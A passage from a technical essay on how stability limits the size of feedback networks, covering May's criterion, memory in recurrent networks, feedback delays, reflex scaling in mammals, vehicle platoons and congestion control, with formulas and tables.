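The most direct objection to premise 2 is that connections can become weaker as their number grows. If each unit goes from 400 inputs to 1,600, halving the strength of every connection leaves May's quantity unchanged. *Fixed-Point Abundances and the Onset of Extinctions in Multispecies Lotka-Volterra Ecosystems* (2026) states that in ecosystems the variance of the interactions has to fall at least in inverse proportion to the number of species. The 1988 model meets this requirement by dividing the variance by n. Neurons adjust the strength of their synapses in a similar way, and AI developers usually choose a network's starting weights according to the number of inputs each unit has.

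Weakening the connections is a good answer to May's criterion for units that respond gradually, but it doesn't help units with a sharp threshold if the threshold is lowered in proportion. In the network where three of five inputs make a unit fire, the unit stays just as sensitive, because three inputs are still enough to reach the threshold.

Excitatory connections also have to weaken faster than the square-root rule suggests. Nozari and Cortés (2018), in *Hierarchical Selective Recruitment in Linear-Threshold Brain Networks Part I*, analysed a network of n units in which a fraction α are excitatory and excite one another with a weight of w. The network has exactly one steady state for every possible input only if

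αnw < 1

When n doubles, w has to halve for the condition to hold. The condition doesn't include inhibition because no amount of it can guarantee a single steady state for every input if the excitatory units don't meet the condition. Inhibition can still keep activity from growing without limit in some networks that don't meet it.

Ennis and colleagues argue that weakening the connections eventually interferes with learning. Their method guarantees stability by treating every connection as if it were excitatory, so it ignores any cancellation of excitation by inhibition. With 10,000 inputs per unit, the average strength has to be below roughly 0.0001, whereas May's criterion allows a typical strength of up to 0.01. They consider such tiny weights impractical in a large, densely connected network and recommend fewer connections, which can then be strong. The problem is much worse for a network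 that must be stable under all conditions than for one that only needs to be stable in the typical case.

### Connections that are not random

Real brains and ecosystems are not random, and May did not think they were. *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) treats the formula as a null model, a calculation of what happens without any organisation. If a large natural system is stable when the formula predicts instability, some feature of its structure must be keeping it stable, and researchers can look for that feature.

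Allesina and Tang, in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, found one such feature in 2012. In May's networks, the effect of unit A on unit B has nothing to do with the effect of B on A. But when a fox eats a rabbit, the fox gains and the rabbit loses, so the two effects have opposite signs. If ρ is the correlation between the two links in a pair, the criterion becomes

σ√(nC)(1 + ρ) < 1

A negative correlation between paired link strengths makes the network more stable, and a positive one makes it less stable. Allesina and Tang compared three cases, using a connectance of 10% and a σ of 0.5. In all three, the link strengths come from a normal distribution, and only the way they are paired differs.

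| Signs of the two links in a pair | Correlation ρ | Size at which the network fails the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite, as with predator and prey | −0.64 | 303 |
| Unrelated, as in May's model | 0 | 41 |
| The same | 0.64 | 15 |

In a brain, the links between two connected neurons have opposite signs when one neuron excites the other and is inhibited in return. They have the same sign when two neurons excite each other. Nozari and Cortés assume in their simulations that 80% of units are excitatory. If pairs formed at random, only 32% would have opposite signs, so these pairs would have to be more common than chance would produce for a brain to benefit much from this effect.

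Other kinds of structure can make a network less stable. Allesina and Tang simulated food webs with the same connectance and σ, and looked for the largest size at which at least half were stable. This was 314 species when predator–prey pairs were placed at random, but 298 and 149 in two standard models of realistic food webs. Ecologists had generally expected realistic webs to be more stable than random ones. May's unstructured networks reached only 50 species in the same test, so the realistic structure removed only part of the stability gained from predator–prey pairs.

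Pairing links in this way usually raises the limit on a network's size but doesn't remove it. At a correlation of −0.64, a network can be about seven and a half times as large as it could without the pairing, but it still becomes unstable if it keeps growing and its links don't weaken. The limit disappears only as ρ approaches −1, when each link is matched by an equal and opposite one. Allesina and Tang conclude that predator–prey networks can be stable at any size if the pairs are coupled tightly enough.

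*Will a Large Complex System be Stable?* (Thorne, 2026) re-examines May's argument without using random matrices. Thorne looks for a Lyapunov function, a measure of the total disturbance that always falls over time. Any system that has one is stable. The simplest candidate is the sum of the squares of all the units' disturbances. Thorne shows that only the imbalance between the two links between a pair of units, which is half the links' sum, can make this total grow. The rest of the interaction moves disturbance from one unit to the other.

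Suppose two units each decay at a rate of 1. If the first drives the second with a weight of 5 and receives −5 in return, the imbalance is zero and the pair is stable despite its strong links. If the return weight is −2 instead, the imbalance is 1.5, which exceeds the decay rate, so the simple measure cannot prove that the pair is stable. The pair is still stable, and a measure that counts one unit's disturbance more heavily than the other's does prove it.

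Thorne's method can test a particular network, including one whose units decay at different rates, whereas May's formula describes what is typical of a large random collection. Thorne presents this as a challenge to May's broad conclusion, but does not apply the method to a real ecosystem or work out how imbalance changes with size. If the imbalances are random, their largest eigenvalue also grows with the square root of the number of links per unit, so a growing network would need increasingly exact matching. Thorne accepts that May's results describe what usually happens in systems without structure, and asks which structures let a system stay stable as it grows.

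### Joining stable modules

Two stable networks can become unstable when they are joined, so building a large network from smaller stable ones isn't enough by itself to keep it stable. For example, if two units each decay at a rate of 1 and excite each other with a weight of 1.5, their activity grows.

*RNNs of RNNs* (Kozachkov, Ennis and Slotine, 2021) uses a theory from control engineering to find ways of joining networks that preserve their stability. The theory concerns contracting systems, in which any two runs with the same input converge exponentially, wherever they start. Contracting networks remain contracting when joined in either of two ways. In a hierarchy, signals go from one network to the next but not back, as in Gardner's example without loops. In a negative-feedback join, signals go both ways, but each connection has a matching one of opposite effect in the other direction,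 so one network loses whatever disturbance the other gains through the join. In the simplest version, a weight of 3 one way requires a weight of −3 the other way.

The combined network is also contracting, so it can be joined to another in the same way, and this can be repeated without limit. The connections can be as strong as the designer likes, and they don't have to weaken as the network grows. This is very close to a counterexample to premise 2. A defender of the premise could say that the matching connections are themselves a form of compensation. They also restrict learning, because the connections in one direction determine those in the other, so only half of the connections between modules can be learned freely.

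Kozachkov and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. The network received each image one pixel at a time, in scrambled order, and then had to name the digit. In the better of two designs, accuracy was 37.1% with one 32-unit module and 89.1% with two, then rose slowly as more were added and levelled off at about 97%. When the team removed the stability restriction on connections between modules in a 24-module network, accuracy fell from 96.7% to 47.0%, so for this network at least, feedback between modules was useful only when it was stable.

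The levelling-off is weak evidence of a maximum useful size, because there was little room for improvement above 97%. A harder test presented small colour photographs, again one pixel at a time. The stable network scored 65.7%, then the best result for a recurrent network with a stability guarantee. A different kind of network without one scored 91.1%, but it had about sixty times as many parameters, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap the stability restriction caused.

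The proof also assumes that signals cross between modules without delay and that the matching connections are exact. Ennis and colleagues acknowledge that the original conditions are much stricter than they would expect of a brain. They derived looser ones for particular layouts, including one where all modules communicate through a single central module. That layout needs far fewer connections than joining every module to every other, and networks that used it were also less disrupted by the loss of individual modules.

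### Keeping most units silent

A network can also be large without having many units active at once. In the model that Nozari and Cortés used, a unit is silent until its total input exceeds a threshold, and a silent unit sends nothing to the others. Only the connections among active units therefore affect stability at any moment. With the values in the earlier example (a σ of 0.05 and a connectance of 10%), a network of a million units could be stable with just under 4,000 (0.4%) of them active.

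Nozari and Cortés studied attention, in which the brain processes what matters for a task and suppresses distractions. Each unit in their network represents a population of neurons. They considered two ways a higher brain area might silence the irrelevant populations, either with a constant inhibitory signal or with one that depends on how active those populations are. In both cases, the whole network can be stable only if the populations left active would be stable on their own. Inhibition can therefore stabilize an unstable network by silencing some populations, but it can't make the remaining ones stable if they would be unstable on their own.

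They suggest that this is how the brain limits the number of active populations while the total number is large. The idea is plausible, but their evidence that large brain networks would otherwise be unstable comes from simulations of random networks, with connection statistics based on measurements of the cortex. Stability declined quickly with size in these simulations. However, they used the same distribution of connection strengths at every size, and the first objection to May's criterion is to this assumption.

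Ecosystem models can also lose species before they become unstable. According to *Fixed-Point Abundances and the Onset of Extinctions in Multispecies Lotka-Volterra Ecosystems*, when species are added without weakening their interactions, the steady state would require a negative number of some species before it would become unstable, so those species die out. An ecosystem can't bring them back, but a brain can silence a population of neurons for one task and use it for the next.

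Silencing units therefore lets a network grow, but the extra units mainly widen the range of things it can do without increasing how many units can work on a problem together. Silencing also requires a control system. Nozari and Cortés assume in their theorems that the inhibitory signals can cancel any input to the populations they silence. In almost all networks, this requires at least as many independent signals as there are populations to silence. If the number of active populations stays fixed while the network grows, nearly every new population needs another inhibitory signal.

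## What a network gives up to remain stable

Almost any network will become stable if its connections are weakened enough. Premise 4 depends on what the network loses as a result. Much of the loss is memory, because activity that dies away quickly can't carry information about the past for long.

### Memory and noise in one unit

In the one-unit loop with gain g, an input of 1 leaves a trace of size g^k after k steps, so the memory lasts roughly 1/(1−g) steps, which is 10 steps at a gain of 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. But noise builds up too. If each step adds independent noise with variance s², the total variance approaches s²/(1−g²).

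The signal-to-noise ratio, which is the squared size of the trace divided by the variance of the noise, takes both effects into account. For an input of 1 that arrived k steps ago, it is

g^(2k)·(1−g²)/s²

The ratios for all past inputs add up to 1/s², whatever the gain. Raising the gain therefore doesn't increase the total. It only moves some of it from recent inputs to older ones:

| Gain g | Share for the newest input | Share for the input 10 steps ago | Share for the input 50 steps ago |
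|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 2.3% | under 0.001% |
| 0.99 | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.7% |

### Holding information and learning to hold it

A unit with a ceiling on its output can do much better if it only has to remember which of two things happened. Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, studied a unit that follows the rule

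x(t) = tanh(w·x(t−1) + input)

Like Fee's memory unit, it has two stable levels if its weight w is above 1, one positive and one negative, so the sign stores one bit. With a weight of 2, the levels are about 0.96 and −0.96. Near either level, each step shrinks a small disturbance to 17% of its size, so the loop has a low gain where it operates. Yet the unit holds its bit indefinitely, as long as no input exceeds about 0.53. With a weight of 1.25, each step leaves 62% of a disturbance, and an input above 0.08 can flip the bit.

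A network that holds information robustly cannot also learn efficiently by gradient descent, the usual training method. Gradient descent works out how a slight change early on would affect the error at the end, but the shrinking that protects the bit from noise also erases the effect of that change. With a weight of 1.25, only about 0.007% of the effect remains after twenty steps, and with a weight of 2, practically none does. Bengio and colleagues showed that this happens in any network that holds information in stable states of this kind. If the network's state is too far from a stable one for disturbances to shrink, noise can push it into the wrong stable state.

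In their experiments, a single unit had to store a bit from the first three steps until step 20. Training rarely succeeded when the noise was strong or the initial weight was small, and it succeeded even less often on longer sequences. The problem grows exponentially with the length of the delay, but the proof doesn't depend on the number of units. The proof also covers only one way of finding the weights, and an engineer could make a reliable memory by setting them by hand. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2013), in *On the difficulty of training recurrent neural networks*, proposed a soft constraint that keeps the learning signal from vanishing and a cap on its size for when it grows too large.

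### Replacing a stable recurrent network with a feedforward one

In *Stable Recurrent Models*, Miller and Hardt (2018) asked what a recurrent network can do if it has to be stable for every input. Like those of Kozachkov and colleagues, their networks have to be contracting, which means that each step must multiply the distance between two runs with the same input by at most λ, a number below 1.

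Inputs from long ago then have almost no influence, so a feedforward network that receives only the last k inputs can produce nearly the same output. The states of the two networks differ by at most ε if

k ≥ log(B/((1−λ)ε)) / log(1/λ)

where B is the most that one input can change the state. If B is 1 and ε is 0.01, 66 inputs are enough when λ is 0.9, and 917 when λ is 0.99. The number of units doesn't appear in the formula, although B may depend on it. A larger network of this kind can respond to recent inputs in more complicated ways, but it can't remember much further back unless λ moves closer to 1. Miller and Hardt also proved that gradient descent leads both networks to nearly the same predictions, provided the learning steps shrink quickly enough.

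They then measured what stability costs in practice. They trained recurrent networks without any restriction on four tasks, and retrained them with one that guaranteed stability. Simple recurrent networks did about as well either way. The difference was larger for long short-term memory networks, or LSTMs, which control their memory with adjustable gates. When an LSTM had to predict the next word of a text, its perplexity rose from 95.7 to 113.2. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better.)

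Stability itself may account for little of that gap. The restriction on LSTMs was stricter than necessary, and Miller and Hardt found that the unrestricted language models were stable on real text when measured over 80 to 100 steps at a time. Instability did help on short pieces of music. Stable networks can't have long-term memory, so if one matches an unstable network, either the task doesn't need such memory or the unstable network lacks it too. These experiments therefore provide little evidence of how much stability reduces performance on tasks that do need long memory.

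### How memory grows with the number of units

Adding units might still help if the network could spread its memory across them. Ganguli, Huh and Sompolinsky (2008), in *Memory traces in dynamical systems*, worked out how much this can achieve. In their model, a single signal enters a network of N units that respond in proportion to their input, and every unit adds independent noise at every step. They measured total memory by adding up the signal-to-noise ratios for all past inputs, as in the one-unit loop. On a scale where one unit has a total memory of 1, they proved that:

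- a network with a "normal" connection matrix has a total memory of exactly 1, whatever its size;
- no network has a total memory above N;
- if the units have a ceiling on their output, the total can't exceed √N.

A network's connection matrix is normal if its patterns of activity are at right angles to one another, so that each fades independently. Symmetric connections always give a normal matrix. A normal network behaves like separate one-unit loops that share the incoming signal, and each loop adds its own noise.

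This does imply a size beyond which more units stop improving memory. Suppose the input has a signal-to-noise ratio of 1,000 and the network needs a ratio of at least 10 to recover a past input. A normal network can then remember at most 100 inputs, however many units it has. More units help up to a point, because the measure ignores confusion between inputs that arrived at different times. In *Short-term memory in neuronal networks through dynamical compressed sensing*, Ganguli and Sompolinsky review an earlier proof that N units can't recover random inputs much more than N steps old, even without noise.

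The result also depends on keeping the total strength of the input fixed as the network grows. If every unit instead received the signal at full strength, total memory would grow in proportion to N even in a normal network.

The simplest way to do better is a chain, in which each unit passes its activity only to the next. If the gain from one unit to the next is α, the memory of an input that has travelled k links is

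α^(2k) / (1 + α² + α⁴ + ... + α^(2k))

In a talk titled *Fisher information, compressed sensing, and the origins of sequence memory*, Ganguli gave the growth rates for the three possible cases. Adding up the formula over all the units gives these totals:

| Gain α | 100 units | 10,000 units | Growth with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 | levels off |
| 1 | 5.2 | 9.8 | in proportion to log N |
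| 1.1 | 19 | 1,738 | in proportion to N |

When the gain is above 1, each link amplifies the signal, so the noise that later units add matters less and less. A chain is stable at any gain, like Gardner's example without loops, but it doesn't meet Miller and Hardt's stricter definition of stability when α is above 1, because disturbances grow before they disappear.

According to *Memory without feedback in a neural network* (2009), some recurrent networks also work by passing activity through a sequence of states, even though their wiring doesn't look like a chain. But the input has to enter in the right place. Lee (2026), in *Finite-Horizon Fisher Memory in Two-Sided Power-Bounded Recurrent Systems*, shows that total memory, averaged over all the ways of feeding a signal into a network, is always 1. In one group of 32-unit networks, the best way gave about 7.7 and the worst 0.0008. Learning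 can find a good way to feed in the signal. When Lee trained only the input and output connections, the input ended up very close to the best choice for the task.

Starting from a chain also helps training. Orhan and Pitkow (2019), in *Improved memory in recurrent neural networks with sequential non-normal dynamics*, trained networks of 100 units to reproduce ten numbers from the start of a 500-step sequence. Training succeeded in 46 of 462 runs that started from a chain, and in none of the runs that started from a normal matrix. A suitable structure therefore makes long memory easier to learn, but about 90% of the runs that started from a chain still failed.

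### Ceilings and error correction

A long amplifying chain isn't physically realistic. With a gain of 1.1 per unit, a signal grows about 12,500-fold by the hundredth unit, and by the ten-thousandth the growth factor has more than 400 digits. Real neurons reach their maximum firing rate long before that.

Ganguli and colleagues dealt with this by spreading the signal over more neurons instead of making each one more active. The first layer of their network has one neuron, the second has two, and so on. With 135 layers, it needs about 9,000 neurons. If each layer takes 10 milliseconds, the network holds a sequence for 1.35 seconds. Doubling that time would take about four times as many neurons, in line with the √N limit.

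Toyoizumi (2012), in *Nearly extensive sequential memory lifetime achieved by coupled nonlinear neurons*, found a way around this limit, which applies to neurons that stay in the part of their range where they respond almost proportionally. Toyoizumi's network is a chain of equal layers, and every neuron receives input from the whole layer before it. What happens to a signal depends on the gain from one layer to the next:

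- **Below 1**, the signal fades after a fixed number of layers, however many neurons there are.
- **At exactly 1**, it neither fades nor grows on average, but noise accumulates, and memory lasts for a time proportional to √N.
- **Above 1**, activity moves towards one of two levels, as in the two-state unit, and each layer removes some of the noise it receives.

Only an unusually large burst of noise can then flip the signal from one level to the other. The probability of this in any layer is roughly e^(−n), where n is the number of neurons per layer, ignoring constants that depend on the noise. Going from 10 to 20 neurons per layer therefore raises the number of layers a signal can typically cross from about 20,000 to nearly 500 million. As a result, n only has to grow with log N, so a network of N neurons can have about N/log N layers. This is a form of redundancy, in which several neurons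 carry the same bit and each layer corrects errors from the one before.

The error-correcting network gives up precision, because each of its chains carries at most one bit per step. At a low noise level, the networks with gains near 1 held more information than the error-correcting network below about 500 neurons, and less above that size. Storing more bits per step requires several chains in parallel.

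A gain of exactly 1 is also hard to maintain. Noise lowers the effective gain of neurons whose output has a ceiling. Toyoizumi therefore argues that the widening network of Ganguli and colleagues would have a gain slightly below 1, and that its memory would stop growing with size unless something corrected the gain. A gain well above 1 needs no such tuning. In a simulation of 4,000 more realistic spiking neurons, arranged in ten chains of twenty layers, most signals reached the last layer after about 100 milliseconds.

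The next table compares how memory grows in the different networks. Memory means total memory for the linear networks and how long a signal lasts for the others. The figure for random networks comes from earlier work that Toyoizumi cites.

| Type of network | Growth of memory | Increase from 10,000 to 1,000,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, normal | none | none |
| Random recurrent, with ceilings | log N | 1.5 times |
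| Layered, with ceilings and a gain of exactly 1 | √N | 10 times |
| Layered, with ceilings and a gain above 1 | N/log N | 67 times |
| Linear chain, with a gain above 1 | N | 100 times |

Only the normal network has a definite useful size for memory. In random networks, returns diminish so quickly that adding neurons barely improves memory, but an error-correcting network of a million neurons needs only 1.5 times as many neurons per step of memory as one of ten thousand.

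A network can sometimes remember more inputs than it has neurons. Ganguli and Sompolinsky studied signals that are zero most of the time. In a simplified model without noise, where 1% of the inputs were nonzero, their reconstruction stayed close to the true signal for up to four times as many steps as there were neurons. The networks that achieve this are a special class of normal recurrent networks, not chains. The best structure therefore depends on how noisy the network is and what it has to remember.

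### Working near chaos

Another objection to premise 4 is that a network may not need to stay far from instability. *Convergent Discovery of Critical Phenomena Mathematics Across Disciplines* (2026) credits Herbert Jaeger's 2001 work with showing that recurrent networks compute best near the boundary between order and chaos. Traces of past inputs fade too soon in a network that is too far on the ordered side, while small differences grow until they drown out the input in one that is too far on the chaotic side. Operating near the boundary makes good use of a network's units, but noise still accumulates at high gain. Whether living brains operate near such a boundary is a separate question.

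Networks can also start out chaotic and learn to produce reliable output. Sussillo and Abbott trained them to do this in "Generating coherent patterns of activity from chaotic neural networks" (2009), which *Dynamics of random recurrent neural networks* (2026) cites among several papers on how chaos can be useful. A trained network can repeat its output only if small disturbances don't grow freely in the activity that produces it, so a network that is chaotic before training can be stable afterwards.

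Constant input can keep a random network out of chaos without any training, and *Optimal Sequence Memory in Driven Random Networks* (2018) finds that changing input can too. Designers then don't have to weaken the network's connections as much as May's formula implies, so the network loses less memory.

### Gates and stored values

An LSTM keeps its memory in cells that follow the rule

c(t) = f·c(t−1) + i·z

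where c is the stored value, z is new information, and f and i are gates that the network sets between 0 and 1 at every step. With f near 1 and i near 0, the cell keeps its value and ignores new information. With f near 0, it clears the value.

The cell is still a one-unit loop with a gain of f, so gates don't eliminate high gain. But they confine it to the cells that are storing a value, and the network can lower it when the value is no longer useful. At an f of 0.999, a value takes 693 steps to halve. Digital arithmetic adds very little noise, so a cell in a computer can run at this gain with almost no drawback, whereas a similar loop of living neurons would accumulate noise. In Miller and Hardt's language models, the influence of old inputs faded in both LSTMs and simple recurrent networks, but more slowly in LSTMs.

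A computer can also store past inputs and read them again later, without a loop to maintain them. Miller and Hardt's feedforward substitute relies on this because it uses the last k inputs at every step. Large language models likewise keep the earlier text available as input. This requires storage and computation, which increase with the length of the record. If the substitute is built as an ordinary feedforward network, it has k times as many weights as the recurrent network it replaces.

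### Costs that grow with size

Growing a network need not change how quickly a stable loop loses information or how hard it is to learn across a long delay, but it can greatly change the precision the network requires.

If a stray connection runs from the last unit back to the first in the amplifying chain with a gain of 1.1, the chain becomes a loop whose gain is the product of all its weights. With 100 units, the network becomes unstable if the stray weight exceeds about 0.00008. With 200 units, the limit is about 0.000000006. A long chain of this kind would therefore need almost perfect isolation from stray connections. Toyoizumi's layers tolerate them much better, because the layers' activity has a ceiling and a very weak connection can deliver only a very weak signal.

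The network's other weights may also have to be more exact. *Inverse Approximation Theory for Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) examines how small errors in the weights affect networks that imitate a system with memory. A linear network can gain units without becoming more sensitive to these errors if the system's memory fades exponentially. But when the memory faded more slowly, as a power of time, networks with more units tolerated only smaller errors.

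## Delay and distance in large feedback systems

Engineers can join stable modules into a stable network of any size, but the proof of this assumes that signals travel between modules instantly. Real signals take time, and in a larger system they usually have further to go. A correction that arrives late can amplify a disturbance that it would have removed had it arrived immediately.

### How late a correction can be

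Suppose x is how far something has drifted from its target, and a feedback loop pushes it back at a rate proportional to the drift. If the loop responds to the drift as it was a time τ ago, then

dx/dt = −k·x(t−τ)

Here τ is the loop delay and k is the correction rate, which plays the part of the gain. Without delay, the loop is stable at any positive k, and a higher k removes disturbances faster. With delay, it is stable only if

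kτ < π/2

At the boundary, x swings back and forth without growing or shrinking, as in x = cos(ωt). The equation then becomes ω·sin(ωt) = k·cos(ωt − ωτ). As k rises from zero, the equation first holds when k = ω and ωτ = π/2, so the correction arrives a quarter of a cycle late. The correction keeps pushing after x has reached the target and carries x just as far to the other side.

| Loop delay | Highest stable correction rate | Time for one full swing at that rate |
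|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 157 per second | 40 ms |
| 50 ms | 31 per second | 200 ms |
| 200 ms | 7.9 per second | 800 ms |

Noise makes the best correction rate lower than the highest stable one. If random pushes add a variance of s² per second, the variance of x settles at

V = s²(1 + sin kτ)/(2k·cos kτ)

The loop lets noise accumulate when k is low and amplifies it through its own oscillations when k is close to the limit. The lowest possible variance is about 1.53s²τ, reached when kτ is about 0.74. Quadrupling the delay therefore quadruples the lowest possible variance.

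This kind of delay affects brains, bodies and machines that act in the world. Inside a computer, an artificial network usually waits for all the signals of one step before it starts the next, so longer wires make it slower without changing its stability.

### Bode's sensitivity integral

Feedback can also reduce some disturbances only by amplifying others. The engineer Hendrik Bode found the rule behind this in the 1940s. It uses the sensitivity S(ω), which is the size of a disturbance of frequency ω with feedback divided by its size without. A sensitivity of 0.1 means that feedback removes 90% of the disturbance, and a sensitivity of 2 means that feedback doubles it. If the feedback loop is stable, the system doesn't run away when left alone, and the loop's gain falls off quickly enough at high frequencies, then

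∫₀^∞ ln|S(ω)| dω = 0

The logarithm is negative at frequencies where feedback reduces disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, so the two must balance for the total to be zero. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down on one part of a waterbed raises another. The rule applies to the loop in the last section if the loop has any delay. Without delay, the loop reduces disturbances at every frequency.

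Delay limits the range of frequencies over which a loop can spread the amplification, because the loop's gain has to be low at frequencies much above 1/τ. Without this limit, the loop could spread the amplification so thinly that the rule would matter little. Suppose a loop cuts disturbances tenfold at all frequencies up to 1 Hz. If it can spread the amplification evenly between 1 and 5 Hz, it makes disturbances there 1.8 times as large. If a longer delay leaves only the range from 1 to 2 Hz, it makes disturbances there ten times as large.

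For a system that is unstable without feedback, such as a standing body, Bode's integral equals π times the sum of the rates at which its unstable patterns grow. Across all frequencies, feedback therefore amplifies disturbances more than it reduces them. But the integral limits only corrections that respond to a disturbance's measured effects. It doesn't limit corrections made in advance, as when a standing passenger sees that the bus is about to brake and leans back.

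### Reflexes from shrews to elephants

Animals offer a natural test, because land mammals range in mass from a few grams to several tonnes. More and Donelan (2018), in *Scaling of sensorimotor delays in terrestrial mammals*, studied the stretch reflex, the fastest reflex available for correcting a leg movement. The signal runs from a stretched muscle to the spinal cord, crosses one synapse and returns to the muscle. They combined their own measurements with earlier ones and found that the total delay, up to the muscle's peak force, is about

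31·M^0.21 milliseconds

where M is the animal's mass in kilograms. In the next table, the correction rates come from applying the condition kτ < π/2 to these delays. The last column gives the delay as a share of the time a foot spends on the ground when the animal is about to break from a trot into a gallop.

| Animal | Delay | Highest stable correction rate | Share of ground contact |
|---|---|---|---|
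| 5 g shrew | 10 ms | 157 per second | 25% |
| 1 kg mammal | 31 ms | 51 per second | 33% |
| 5,000 kg elephant | 180 ms | 8.7 per second | 60% |

The elephant's delay is about 17 times the shrew's, but its legs also move more slowly, so relative to the duration of its movements, its delay is only about twice the shrew's. More and Donelan had expected a larger disadvantage. But delay is a serious problem for fast runners of any size. At a sprint, a shrew takes almost half of the time its foot is on the ground to respond, and an animal of about 200 kg, such as a large deer, takes nearly all of it, so if the deer steps in a hole, it can't correct the step with the same leg.

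Muscles account for about 70% of the delay at every size, so these figures don't carry over directly to loops inside a brain. More and Donelan also had few measurements for three of the shorter parts of the delay and assumed that these parts don't change with size. Large bodies also take longer to move once the muscles start pulling. According to *Scaling of inertial delays in terrestrial mammals*, the time needed to overcome a body's inertia grows as M^0.28 to M^0.35, faster than the reflex delay does.

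A follow-up paper, *Effects of sensorimotor delays and muscle force capacity limits* (Mohamed Thangal, More and colleagues, 2026), simulated two emergencies in mammals of all sizes. In one, the animal trips and has to swing its leg forward. In the other, it has to recover from a push. With simple feedback based on delayed signals about position and speed, recovery took about seven times as long as the delay. Stronger muscles would seldom have helped, because higher gains would have made the response unstable or caused it to overshoot.

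By their formulas, recovering from a trip takes about 1.1 times as long as a leg swing in a sprinting shrew and 1.9 times as long in an elephant. Simple feedback is therefore too slow at both ends of the size range. Real animals recover from trips, so they must also rely on something else.

### Slower movement and prediction

Large animals can compensate for longer nerve delays by moving more slowly. At top speed, elephants are almost 90% slower than the trend in smaller animals would predict. More and Donelan calculate that a trotting elephant has about the same delay, relative to the duration of its movements, as a galloping shrew. Weak muscles and the strain on bones may also keep large animals slow. Springy muscles and the geometry of legs can resist some disturbances without any signal from the nerves. Thicker nerve fibres would shorten the delay, but fewer would fit in a nerve.

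Animals can also send a complete, preplanned command instead of correcting the movement as it unfolds. In the simulated trip, the fastest possible preplanned command was about four times as fast as feedback in the smallest animals and a little over twice as fast in the largest. That comparison assumes a perfect command. A real command can be based on a wrong estimate of the body or the push, and without feedback the animal can't correct the error.

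Prediction combines the two methods. Some neuroscientists think the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, works like a Smith predictor, a device from control engineering. It takes the latest delayed measurement, adds the calculated effect of every command sent since then, and bases the next correction on the result. In the simple loop, an exact predictor removes the condition on kτ entirely, and the variance becomes

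V = s²τ + s²/(2k)

A high enough correction rate makes the second term arbitrarily small. The first term remains because it comes from random pushes the loop has not yet measured. Prediction therefore removes the limit on stability but lowers the best possible variance by only about a third, from 1.53s²τ to s²τ. If the predictor's model of the system is wrong, a high correction rate can make the loop unstable again.

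People can learn to compensate for long feedback delays. Mohamed Thangal and colleagues describe experiments in which a robotic simulator added 400 ms to the natural delay of 100 to 160 ms in the feedback that people use to stand upright. The participants learned to balance with training. Large animals may have an advantage in compensating for delays. More and Donelan suggest that they have more time for the calculations that prediction requires, because a synapse takes only about 0.7 ms, which is short compared with an elephant's movements.

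### Disorder in a line of vehicles

Distance can cause problems even when signals arrive instantly. In *Coherence in Large-Scale Networks* (2011), Bamieh, Jovanović and colleagues studied large groups of units that respond only to their near neighbours while random disturbances push every unit. The simplest case is a platoon, a line of vehicles that each adjust their speed to keep the right distance from the vehicles ahead and behind.

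In a simulated platoon of 100 vehicles, the gaps between neighbours stayed fairly steady, but the line as a whole slowly stretched and contracted. This differs from string instability, in which a disturbance at the front grows as it passes down the line. When Bamieh and colleagues disturbed only the first vehicle, the effect did not grow.

The accordion motion comes from long waves. A wave as long as the whole platoon changes each gap only slightly, so each vehicle makes only a slight correction. The mathematics is easiest for N units in a ring, each with a single value that it moves towards its neighbours' values. A pattern that repeats n times round the ring fades at the rate

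2β(1 − cos(2πn/N))

where β is the strength of each correction. In a ring of 100, the longest wave fades about a thousand times more slowly than the shortest. In a ring of 1,000, it fades about 100,000 times more slowly. Noise piles up in these slow patterns, as it does in the one-unit loop when the gain is close to 1.

When units have neighbours in more spatial dimensions, long waves make up a smaller fraction of the possible patterns. Bamieh and colleagues measured disorder as the variance of each unit's deviation from the group average. The table shows how this variance grows with the total number of units, M.

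| Dimensions | Units with a single value | Vehicles that sense only relative position and speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a line) | M | M³ |
| 2 (a flat grid) | log M | M |
| 3 (a solid lattice) | no growth | M^(1/3) |
| 4 | no growth | log M |
| 5 or more | no growth | no growth |

A platoon that grows from 100 vehicles to 1,000 therefore has about 1,000 times the variance, and its typical deviation is about 32 times as large. Bamieh and colleagues proved that no linear feedback rule of this local, uniform kind can improve on these growth rates if the average strength of the corrections is fixed. In the ring, increasing β in proportion to M would keep disorder constant, but the corrections would have to get stronger as the ring grew.

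If each vehicle also measures its position and speed relative to a fixed plan for the whole group, disorder no longer grows in any dimension, even though each vehicle still communicates only with its neighbours. Measuring just one of the two reduces the growth in a line from M³ to M. Air resistance has a similar effect because it depends on a vehicle's actual speed and not on its neighbours' speeds.

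The theorem also shows that a large network may still work well when its largest eigenvalue, on which May's criterion depends, is close to the limit of stability. In every dimension, the slowest pattern fades more slowly as the network grows, so its eigenvalue moves towards that limit. Yet in a three-dimensional lattice of single-valued units, disorder does not increase as the network grows.

Bamieh and colleagues studied regular lattices and left open what "dimension" should mean in other networks. Brains have long fibres that connect distant regions directly, so these growth rates don't apply to brains without modification.

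### Scaling gain with delay on the internet

When too much data arrives at a link in a data network, the senders have to slow down, but they learn of the congestion only after a signal has travelled back to them. *Scalable Laws for Stable Network Congestion Control* (Paganini, Doyle and Low, 2001) presents a control scheme that stays stable with any layout of links and any delays. *On the Stability of Networks Operating TCP-like Congestion Control* (Vinnicombe, 2002) derives conditions under which a similar scheme is stable, and senders and links can meet these conditions without central control.

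A fuller version of the first scheme appears in Paganini, Wang and colleagues (2003), in *Congestion control for high performance, stability and fairness in general networks*. Each link has a "price", a congestion signal that rises while traffic exceeds a target and falls while traffic is below it. Each sender adds up the prices along its route and slows down as the total rises. Three adjustments keep the gain of the whole loop under control:

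- Each sender measures its round-trip time τ and divides the strength of its response by it. With one sender and one link, the correction rate is k = α/τ, where α is a constant, so kτ equals α whatever the delay.
- Each sender's response is proportional to its own share of the traffic. The shares on a link add up to 1, so a thousand senders together have the same gain as one, and nobody has to count them.
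- Each sender divides its response by the largest number of congested links it expects on its route.

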